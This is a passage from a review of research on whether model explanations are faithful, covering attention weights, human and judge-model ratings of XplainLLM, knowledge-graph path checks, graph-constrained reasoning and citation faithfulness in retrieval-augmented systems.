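Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They also objected that the search for alternative attention weights was done separately for each text, without a model that would produce those weights. So they trained complete models to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights. This was harder than adjusting the weights text by text, but it often worked.

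They then gave the weights from both kinds of model to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and only 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original weights are therefore meaningful, in that they pick out words that help predict the correct verdict. But this result doesn't show how far the original model relied on those words.

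The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence of weak correlation convincing. They also wrote that the alternative weights should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious. They mainly defended attention as a plausible explanation and a partial view into the model. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached a similar middle position, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

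Researchers still cite both sides of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, then tests it by removing the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Passing such a test is evidence for that particular ranking, whether or not attention is a reliable explanation in general.

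Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test, and the most relevant to graphs, was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the models. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Graph Soft Counter amounts to a similar test for graph networks, because it adds up links without any attention and still does better than QA-GNN. Wang and colleagues also found that pruning QA-GNN removed much of the layers that compute attention scores. If those layers shrank to zero, every raw score would be zero, and a concept with $n$ neighbours would give each of them the weight $1/(n+1)$, because QA-GNN also counts the concept itself. A ranking by attention would then reflect only how many neighbours concepts have.

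Attention is also less directly connected to the answer in a graph network than in a text classifier, because it weights values that earlier layers have already mixed, and the final scorer also receives the language model's encoding of the text. However, XplainLLM gives the last layer's attention weights to that scorer, so they could affect the answer directly, but this would need testing too.

The best evidence for attention comes from Yasunaga and colleagues. They tested QA-GNN on a question that asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. QA-GNN correctly chose "art supply", and in its last layer the node for the question and option gave strong attention to "round brush" but little to "hair". When they removed the "not", attention moved to "hair" and the answer changed to "hair brush". QA-GNN also improved on RoBERTa-large by 4.6 points on questions with negation,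 compared with 0.6 for MHGRN. Most of that improvement disappeared when they cut the links between the node for the question and option and the rest of the graph.

So the graph network probably does help with negation, and attention can change sensibly along with the answer. But changing the question first changes the language model's output, which feeds both the attention and the final scorer, so attention and answer could change together without one causing the other. One could test this by keeping the question fixed, forcing attention back onto "hair", and seeing whether the answer changes. QA-GNN's developers also chose this example themselves, and in another of their examples the model failed on a double negation.

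### Teaching attention which concepts matter

Ordinary training rewards a system only for correct answers, so attention never gets any direct instruction about which concepts to favour. Chan and colleagues tried to supply it. They first measured the importance of each concept or path by removing it:

$$\phi(u) = p(x, G) - p(x, G \setminus u)$$

$x$ is the text of the question and one option, $G$ is the graph for that pair, and $u$ is the concept or path being scored. $p$ is the probability the system gives the option, so $\phi(u)$ is how much that probability falls without $u$. This is the comprehensiveness measure applied to one element at a time. Chan and colleagues reversed its sign for wrong options, marked the highest-scoring elements as useful, and trained a new system's attention to predict those marks.

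This usually lowered accuracy. With RoBERTa-large and MHGRN, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 73.1% to 70.0%. Chan and colleagues think the method makes the system use the graph even where it doesn't help. Results were better when they also trained the system to predict whether the graph was worth using for a given option. That version improved on the best ordinary alternative by up to 2.76 points.

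One of their control experiments is more informative about attention than the main result. They trained MHGRN's attention to match concepts picked at random, and accuracy was 73.1%, the same as with ordinary training. Because random choices can't be predicted for new questions, this training would tend to spread attention evenly, though the published accuracy figures don't show how far it did. If attention did become nearly even, MHGRN can answer these questions just as accurately without its learned attention. Random targets did lower accuracy in other systems, such as RN, where it fell from 71.4% to 69.1%.

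Better-trained attention would not necessarily be a better explanation. Because the sign is reversed, the marks show what would help the system reach the correct answer, and Chan and colleagues describe them as showing what the model "should use". For the wrong answer "clean room", the marked concepts would tend to be ones that count against it. The marks also come from an earlier system, and the new one may depend on different concepts.

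The measurement itself is more promising than the attention trained on it. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that other researchers have asked why anyone needs faithful attention when methods for measuring importance already exist. Applied to XplainLLM, such a method would remove each concept from the graph in turn and rank the concepts by how far the probability of the model's answer fell. A graph has up to 200 concepts, so this takes at most 200 more runs of the small graph network for the chosen option, and the language model's numbers for the text can be reused. The ranking would miss concepts that can substitute for one another. But for Lucy's question, it would at least measure whether removing "abiogenesis" made "unfeeling" less likely.

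## What ratings by people and judge models measure

Chen and colleagues had people and language models rate the quality of XplainLLM's explanations. The researchers did not alter the explained models to see whether the answers changed.

### The human study

Three specialists in language processing and 50 members of the public rated 20 randomly chosen explanations. They saw each explanation with the question, the answer options and the answer given by the model being explained, and marked seven statements as disagree (1), neutral (2) or agree (3). Chen and colleagues converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 rated the same seven statements.

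| The explanation is ... | Specialists | Public | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good overall | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| understandable | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| trustworthy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| satisfying | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| detailed enough | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| complete | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| accurate | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

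Some averages in the paper's text do not match this table. The text reports an average of 0.91 for GPT-3.5-turbo, although every score in its column is 0.98. It also reports 0.92 for GPT-4, whose column averages 0.89, and puts the public's overall rating at 0.87 instead of 0.85.

In the LMExplainer paper, Chen and colleagues present the same table as an evaluation of explanations for RoBERTa-large's answers. The two papers probably report the same study, which may not have covered XplainLLM's explanations for Llama-3-8B.

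Members of the public rated explanations of correct answers 0.87 for accuracy and explanations of wrong answers 0.64. They also rated explanations of wrong answers as less understandable, at 0.74 compared with 0.91. If every explanation received the same number of ratings, the published averages imply that only two or three of the 20 explanations were for wrong answers, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

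It is also unclear what "accurate" meant to the raters. Chen and colleagues instructed them to agree if the explanation "accurately reflects the AI model's decision-making", but elsewhere in the same appendix define the measure as a match with the rater's own knowledge or expectations. Raters can judge only the second from the text. If one model answered "fridge" by relying on the cold and another by relying on "Tuesday", but both came with the same explanation, raters would have to score the two alike.

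The raters probably marked down the explanations of wrong answers because they could see that the answers were wrong. Those explanations may also have been less faithful, but the raters had no way of knowing that.

On the trust question, the description for "disagree" called the explanation unclear or convoluted, which is word for word the description for "disagree" under understandability. Raters who understood an explanation perfectly but didn't believe it had no suitable option. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between trust and understandability and suggest that clearer explanations increase trust, but the shared wording could account for some of the correlation.

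Even careful readers may be unable to work out from a text how a model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on the chain-of-thought of two models solving easy arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one that a marked sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% by chance. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

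The test is somewhat unfair to the readers. In one example, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few people would call a reason. Deleting a sentence like that can change what the model writes next without changing its answer. Still, the earlier sentence did influence the later one, and readers did not detect this from the text.

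### The debugger-score

XplainLLM's debugger-score comes from a single prompt to a judge model, GPT-4-turbo. The prompt instructs the judge to act as an expert debugger of language models and includes the question, the options, the explained model's answer and the explanation. LMExplainer's version also lists the reason-elements. The judge rates the explanation from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (whether it accurately represents the processes that led to the answer), completeness (whether it covers all the important processes) and accuracy (how precisely it reflects the way the explained model makes decisions). The overall score is the average of the three ratings.

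Chen and colleagues describe this as a comparison between the explained model and a simulated "perfect" one, but no second model is run, and the judge only imagines one. They cite as inspiration work from 2023 in which a language model reads an explanation of a neuron and predicts when the neuron will be active, and researchers then compare the prediction with the neuron's recorded activity. The debugger-score includes no such comparison. The judge doesn't see the explained model's attention weights, option probabilities or parameters, and nobody reruns that model with anything changed. An explanation could therefore get the same score whether or not it describes how the model works.

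The explanation for "unfeeling" got 4 for faithfulness and the one for "clean room" got 1, although both interpret a list of odd words. The judge objected that the second attributed abstract thought to a model that works by statistical patterns, but this applies equally to the first, which refers to the model's understanding of terms. The obvious difference is that only "unfeeling" is the correct answer. Other differences are that the "unfeeling" text describes its words as seemingly unrelated, and that XplainLLM's prompt includes an instruction to the judge not to be too strict.

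LMExplainer gives stronger evidence of what the score tracks. Its prompt equates a score of 1 with 0% accuracy for the explained model and a score of 5 with 100%. Chen and colleagues then tested whether users could use the scores to decide when to trust an answer. With a cut-off of 3, the faithfulness score and the accuracy score each separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

They present this as a success, and it is useful for catching wrong answers, but it is a bad sign for a measure of faithfulness. An accurate measure of faithfulness could separate right from wrong answers perfectly only if every right answer had a faithful explanation and every wrong answer an unfaithful one. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled the chain-of-thought behind nearly 1,200 answers. The experts judged 48% of the chains behind wrong answers faithful and 23% of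 those behind right answers unfaithful.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-4-turbo, which can answer most of these questions itself, gave high scores to explanations for answers that matched its own. To check, researchers could give the judge each question and answer without the explanation. If it still scored right answers higher than wrong ones, the explanations would add nothing to the score. Researchers could also train a model to follow a known bad rule, such as the one about Tuesday, and see whether the judge scored the true explanation higher than a plausible false one. XplainLLM's prompt no longer mentions accuracy percentages, so its scores may follow correctness less closely, but the judge still only reads the explanations.

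Chen and colleagues also used the debugger-score in their 20-question test of whether examples from XplainLLM improve the explanations that five models write. The table gives each model's scores without the examples and then with them.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.50 → 3.45 | 2.95 → 3.05 | 3.65 → 3.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.67 → 4.05 | 3.10 → 3.65 | 3.95 → 4.10 |
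| Llama-3-8B | 3.50 → 3.35 | 2.65 → 2.85 | 3.60 → 3.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.60 → 3.95 | 2.85 → 3.10 | 3.80 → 4.05 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70 → 3.75 | 2.90 → 3.05 | 3.80 → 3.80 |

Completeness rose for all five models, but faithfulness rose for three and fell for two. With 20 questions, a change of 0.05 is one point on one question, so the faithfulness results for GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral-8x7B show no real change.

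GPT-4-turbo gained the most, but its gain is the hardest to trust. Its faithfulness score rose to 4.05 even though its lists of "reasoning elements" only imitate the stored examples. GPT-4-turbo also judged its own explanations. Because the system prefers examples with high debugger-scores, the models were often imitating texts that GPT-4-turbo had already scored well.

### What ratings are good for

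Ratings are the right evidence for some claims, such as whether readers find an explanation clear. Clarity matters because a faithful explanation that nobody can follow is not much use. The public rated XplainLLM's explanations 0.89 for understandability, which is decent evidence that they read well.

Usefulness is harder to establish by asking people, because they can feel helped when they haven't been. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

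Explanations can also make people rely on a model more without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this effect on average, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. People who saw only the AI's predictions already relied more on the correct ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, warns that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer may make the error harder to notice. High ratings for trust and satisfaction would not reveal these problems.

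### Whether agreement with people predicts faithfulness

A better defence of human judgement is that it might predict faithfulness without directly measuring it, because a capable model may well rely on the same words a person would. The results of DeYoung and colleagues count against this, since the method that agreed least with people did best on their faithfulness tests. However, those results come from one weak classifier.

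Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for such a relationship with an improved perturbation test. Removing almost any words changes a model's output, so a score for the words an explanation cites means little without knowing how random words would do. ICE keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest, deletes or replaces the others, and calculates how much of the model's original score remains:

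$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

NSR stands for normalized score retention. Here, $r$ is the set of kept words, $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on the full text, $s(x_o^r)$ is the score after method $o$ changes the text, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score on an empty text. Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so NSR is (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

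ICE repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" do better than 46 of them, their win rate is 92%. A win rate of about 50% means the explanation did no better than chance. In 18 of the 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random words.

For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rate with the overlap between the top-ranked words and the words people had highlighted. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but there could still be a weaker one.

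The faithfulness measure also depends heavily on the method used to compute it, which could hide a relationship. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, attention's win rate for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. All three models in the comparison were also small, with at most seven billion parameters.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models label a text, edit it as little as possible to change their own label, and then label the edited version. They counted an edit as faithful if the label changed, and measured agreement with people by the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence. Larger models did better on both measures, so faithfulness and agreement with people rose together across models.

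But Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made each model identify the key evidence before editing it, which raised agreement with people but lowered faithfulness. Agreement may therefore help to guess which of two models explains itself better, but it is a poor target, and XplainLLM's human review aims for something very similar. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly concluded that, for image classifiers trained with the help of explanations, we cannot infer how faithful the explanations are from how plausible they are.

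### How reliable judge models are

Chen and colleagues support their use of judge models by comparing the models' ratings with the specialists'. Overall ratings correlated at 0.70 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.60 for GPT-4. This is evidence that a judge model can partly replace a specialist who reads the text, but neither could see what the explained model did. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly argues that researchers across the field often check whether judge models agree with people and give the same scores when run again, but pay less attention to whether the scores measure what they are supposed to.

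The best evidence for judge models comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chain-of-thought. Judge models usually agreed best with labels made by experts. On logic questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the better of two judge prompts scored 77.7 out of 100, while the best perturbation test scored 52.6. However, the experts labeled the text by reading it and looking for signs such as skipped steps. A judge model that looks for the same signs has an advantage over a test of the model itself, whether or not the labels are right about the model. The judges also did worse on text from stronger models. On questions about common misconceptions, the same prompt scored 76.1 for Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning and 50.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

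Judge models make mistakes even when everything they need is in the text. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, use "faithful" to mean that each written step follows from the earlier ones and that no important step is missing. They took 450 sound solutions to mathematical problems and damaged them in known ways. Three judge models caught 83% to 95% of the illogical steps, but also rejected 10% to 30% of the sound ones. The judges still gave solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness when 70% of the middle steps were missing. Rating completeness for the debugger-score is harder, because the judge has to notice what an explanation leaves out about a process the judge has never seen.

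Irrelevant information can sway judges as well. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked judge models to compare pairs of summaries and changed only the labels attributing each summary to a kind of system. Both the rankings and the reasons the judges gave for them shifted towards the labels. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 judge models reject it about 13 percentage points less often on average. (Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter.) This casts doubt on the debugger-score even as a way to catch wrong answers, because XplainLLM's explanation writer is instructed to support whatever answer the model chose.

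Judge models may also agree weakly with experts in specialised fields. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) mostly found only fair agreement between judge models and a legal expert, and this result is uncertain because it is based on 30 documents.

How well a judge model does also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations of why a set of rules led to a refusal. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The explanation mentioned only the assets. This was a true reason, but the family could reduce its assets and still be refused. Judge models approved nearly all of the explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would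 work, a strong judge model gave verdicts close to those calculated from the rules.

A capable judge can determine whether the advice would work, because the rules and the application together contain enough information to decide. But even a good judge with a careful prompt cannot tell from a question, an answer and an explanation whether "abiogenesis" influenced the model's choice of "unfeeling", because they do not contain that information.

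## Reasoning paths checked against a knowledge graph

A judge model can assess an explanation only from its text. But if the explanation is a chain of facts, a program can look up each fact in a knowledge graph.

One benchmark question asks what language people speak in the country that contains Corfu. The graph includes these triples, slightly simplified here: (Corfu, division of, Greece) and (Greece, language spoken, Greek). The first ends at Greece, where the second begins, so together they lead from an entity in the question to the answer. A chain like this is called a *valid path*. "Valid" describes how the chain relates to the graph, and a model can state a valid path without having used it.

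### Checking written steps against the graph

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checked the chain-of-thought of six models against a knowledge graph. It used 1,421 questions from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and 1,813 from GrailQA, each requiring at least two links to answer. Both benchmarks draw on Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples about people, places, works and other named things.

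The models wrote numbered steps, one fact to a step. For each step, a program fetched the ten triples with the most similar embeddings and scored them:

$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the cosine similarity between the step and the triple. The terms $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ range from 0 to 1 and measure how fully the step contains the names of the triple's first and second entities. The program kept the triple with the highest score.

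It then ran three tests in order. If any step scored below 0.7, the chain had a factual error. If every step passed but some triple did not begin where the previous one ended, the chain was incoherent. If the chain passed both tests, the third test checked whether its final answer was right.

A model can answer correctly even when its reasoning path fails the check against the knowledge graph. For example, when asked for the present currency of the country that used the Brazilian cruzado, the model correctly answered "Brazilian real". But both of its steps matched the same triple, which connects the cruzado with Brazil, so the path never reached the real.

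The table compares F1 scores for answers and for valid paths. Here, F1 also penalises refusals and badly formatted replies.

| Model (parameters) | CWQ answers | CWQ paths | Gap | GrailQA answers | GrailQA paths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion) | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen (14 billion) | 40.4 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
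| Vicuna (33 billion) | 44.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 49.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT (175 billion, unconfirmed) | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with model size, perhaps because larger models know more answers without having to reason. The gap does grow with size on GrailQA, but on CWQ ChatGPT has a smaller gap than either Qwen model. The growth on GrailQA is partly because larger models get more answers right. The largest model did better there when measured by valid paths per 100 right answers, with about 18 for ChatGPT and about 12 for the smaller Qwen.

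When two doctoral students checked 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, they found that the program had recognised only 84% of the chains they considered correct and had accepted a few they considered incorrect. If these error rates held for all of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, its path score would be about 42 instead of 37, and the gap would shrink from 12.7 points to under 8.

The 0.7 threshold can also be too lenient. When a step names both entities in full, the two name terms add up to 2, so a similarity of 0.1 is enough to pass. "Greece banned the Greek language" would probably count as a match for (Greece, language spoken, Greek). In one published case, the program matched "Rihanna was raised in Barbados" to a triple about her nationality.

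Nguyen and colleagues also had the models classify ready-made paths as valid or invalid. Averaged over the four kinds of path in the test, ChatGPT's accuracy was 90% and Llama-2's was 78%, which they take as evidence that models can recognize valid reasoning. But three of the four kinds were invalid, so a model that rejected every path would have scored 75%. Llama-2 came close to doing that, accepting only 19% of the valid paths.

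All six models date from 2023, so these figures are not estimates for current models. A model that knows more facts should write fewer false steps, but it will also more often know the answer before writing any steps, so the gap could have widened or narrowed. Finding out which would require running the same questions and checker on a current model. Researchers still assess paths separately from answers, as *The Path Matters* (2026) does for small language models.

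### Systems that answer by way of a path

Instead of checking a path afterwards, some systems find one first and base the answer on it.

In *Reasoning on Graphs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B to begin with a plan, a sequence of relations without entities. For the Corfu question, a plan could be "division of", then "language spoken". A search program follows the three most probable plans through Freebase and collects every path that fits. The model then reads these paths and answers. Its first answer was right for 85.7% of the questions in WebQSP and 62.6% of those in CWQ, compared with 64.4% and 34.6% for Llama-2-7B without the graph.

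The paths clearly affected the answers, since randomly retrieved paths led to worse answers than no paths. On WebQSP, the system's F1 score was 70.8 with its own plans, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random paths.

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model explore the graph one link at a time, without any training. At each step, the model selects the three most promising relations attached to the current entity, then the three most promising entities they lead to, and checks whether it has enough information to answer. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on WebQSP to 82.6%, from 67.3% with ordinary chain-of-thought.

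If three rounds of searching are not enough, the system answers from the model's memory alone. Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the correct answers on three benchmarks relied only on what the model already knew, and about 7% more combined its knowledge with the graph. In one example, the system has to find a country's majority party, starting from Canberra. The graph links Canberra to Australia and Australia to its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, but his party comes from the model's memory, so the path in the graph stops one step short of the answer.

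### Graph-constrained reasoning, step by step

In both systems, the model can still misstate a path when it writes its explanation. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by controlling which words the model can write.

A program first collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens and stores the tokens in a prefix tree. Paths that begin the same way share a branch of the tree, so the program can quickly find every permitted next token.

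A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiments, then writes a path one token at a time. The probability of a path is

$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_{i} P_\phi(w_i \mid q, w_{1:i-1})\; C(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $w$ is the path and $w_i$ is its $i$-th token. $P_\phi$ is the probability the model gives that token, given the question and the preceding tokens. $C$ is 1 if the token continues a stored path and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model has written "Corfu, division of" and gives "Italy" a probability of 0.6 and "Greece" 0.3. No stored path continues with "Italy", so its probability becomes zero, and the model writes "Greece".

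Once the path is complete, the constraint ends and the model writes a tentative answer. The system keeps the ten most probable path-answer pairs and passes them to a larger model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, which writes the final answer without any constraint.

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a similar method that does not list the paths in advance. At first, the method permits only triples that include the entity in the question, then it permits more after each triple the model writes.

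With ChatGPT as the larger model, the output of graph-constrained reasoning included a correct answer for 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. ChatGPT alone reached 59.3% and 34.7%. Luo and colleagues also tried the method on 100 CommonsenseQA questions, using ConceptNet as the knowledge graph. The number of correct answers rose from 79 to 85 for ChatGPT and from 91 to 94 for GPT-4o-mini.

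They also report "100% faithful reasoning", but they measure it only among correct answers and count reasoning as faithful if its path is in the graph, which the constraint guarantees.

### Why a valid path may not be the reason

A model may have learned from ordinary text to associate "Corfu" with "Greek". It could answer from that association and write the two triples about Greece only because the prompt asks for a path. The result would still pass every check described so far.

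One of the published examples suggests that something like this happens. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the small model without the constraint wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer contradicts the path, so the model can't simply have read it off. With the constraint, the path and the answer both give Mobile. The model may now be using the path, or the constraint may have corrected the path while the answer still comes from memory.

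The totals raise the same doubt. When Luo and colleagues removed the constraint, the proportion of CWQ questions answered correctly hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers still had a path that was in the graph. On WebQSP, accuracy fell too, so the constraint did help the system find answers there.

*KG-TRACES* (2025) describes a model that labels each claim it writes as coming from the graph or as its own inference. The supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims labelled as coming from the graph. This is good evidence that most of those claims are grounded, but a model could attach the same label to a fact from its training data.

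Conversely, a sound explanation can fail the check. A model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut, and the step scored only 0.57 because the graph gives the place as Easton, a town in Connecticut. Nguyen and colleagues also searched a graph much smaller than Freebase. They built it by merging the triples that the benchmarks' database queries return, so a correct chain that used other facts could fail to match. The students who checked the program compared the chains with the same reference paths, so their review would not have revealed this problem.

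A chain sometimes has to include a false step to be faithful. If a model has wrongly learned that Corfu is in Italy and answers "Italian" for that reason, an accurate explanation has to include that error. The path check would reject the explanation because of the error, although a developer would need to know about it.

### Finding both facts without connecting them

The best evidence that a correct chain can be misleading comes from questions about text. HotpotQA gives a model ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a question asking which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. A reader should find the year, 1947, and then look for a country that became independent then. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model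 can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

They call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it by running the model twice, each time leaving out a different one of the two necessary paragraphs. They then take the answer the model gave with more confidence. Neither run had both facts, so if that answer is right, the model was able to reach it without connecting them.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score of 71.9 on the original questions. Subtracting what it could achieve through disconnected reasoning left only 17.5 points, about the same as for a much simpler system. To check the test, Trivedi and colleagues built a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored nearly the same on the test as on the original questions, as it should if the test works.

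A model can name the right evidence without combining it. An XLNet model trained on the incomplete inputs identified the two necessary paragraphs with an F1 score of 91.2, although it never saw both at once. A model could assemble a valid path in the same way, finding each fact separately because it resembles part of the question.

The test can unfairly penalize a model that learned a missing fact in training. For example, a model could use its training to connect 1947 with India's independence and still lose credit. Current models have learned far more facts than XLNet had, so this problem would be worse for them. The 17.5-point result also comes from one old model on one benchmark, HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs rather than triples.

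Models that write out their evidence before answering can also get the evidence wrong. Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, examined a system that lists passage titles and supporting sentences before answering. It sometimes answered correctly after listing the wrong passages. Adding a graph network that links names to the passages about them raised the share of exactly correct evidence lists on HotpotQA from 61.5% to 63.2%, and of exactly correct answers from 65.3% to 66.5%. These scores don't show whether the answers depended on the listed evidence.

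### The choice among permitted paths

Confining a model to the graph prevents it from inventing links but usually leaves it many paths to choose from. ConceptNet, for example, has identical links from "river" to "waterfall" and to "bridge".

Freebase has similar cases. One question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, the St. Louis Cardinals. The search in *Reasoning on Graphs* found two paths with identical relations, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium. Its explanation repeated the path and described Busch Stadium as "the stadium associated with" the team. In the graph, that is equally true of Roger Dean Stadium, so the explanation doesn't show why the model chose Busch Stadium.

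The choice of paths has a large effect on accuracy. Luo and colleagues tested graph-constrained reasoning using Llama-3.1-8B to find the paths. The system's success rate on WebQSP was 28% when Llama had not been trained to find useful paths and 93% when it had, although both versions could write only paths that are in the graph. The untrained version also did much worse than ChatGPT alone, so poorly chosen paths can cause the larger model to get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly.

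*Reasoning on Graphs* and *Graph-constrained Reasoning* both train the model on the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its answer, so it may learn to prefer paths that don't express what the question asks. For "Who is the child of Alice?", Luo and colleagues give a path from Alice to her husband Bob and on to Bob's child Charlie. Both triples may be true even if Charlie is Bob's child from an earlier marriage. *StressEval* (2026) lists "path confusion" as a type of failure, in which a misleading path is shorter than the true one.

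Scores for path quality can add to the problem. The scoring guide in *GraphWalker* (2026) reserves its top mark of 10 for the most efficient route. That is sensible for a search system, but a model that took a detour and reported it accurately would score lower than one that took the same detour and reported a shorter path.

Luo and colleagues also tested a version of *Reasoning on Graphs* without the final reading step. It returned every entity at the end of a retrieved path, so the paths alone determined the answers. These paths are a faithful account of how the system got from its plans to its answers, though not of why it chose those plans. But the F1 score on CWQ fell from 56.2 to 22.3, because many paths that fit the plans end at wrong answers.

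Graph-constrained reasoning avoids most of that loss by letting the larger model select from ten paths. Precision on CWQ (the share of returned answers that are correct) was 61.1% with the larger model and 32.8% without it. Much of the selection therefore takes place in a model that the graph does not constrain. If the system shows a user one of the ten paths beside the answer, the user can be sure that the path is in the graph, but not that the larger model relied on it.

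## Whether the cited facts were used to reach the answer

Many systems put retrieved triples or passages in a language model's prompt and ask the model to cite the ones it used. A reader can check whether a cited fact supports the answer, but the text alone doesn't show whether the fact influenced the answer.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One passage states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that takes its answer from the first passage will cite that passage, but a model that answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a passage that agrees may cite it too, producing identical output.

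Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. They define a faithful citation as one that supports the statement and also helped to cause it, which combines being grounded with being faithful. A citation can meet either condition without the other. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a passage, citing that passage correctly identifies the source of the mistake, even though the passage doesn't support the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a statement "corroborative" and sources that caused it "contributive". *ProvenAI* (2026) scores support and causation separately, by comparing the cited titles with the expected ones and by removing each source to see whether the answer or the citations change.

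### Citing triples from a supplied subgraph

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

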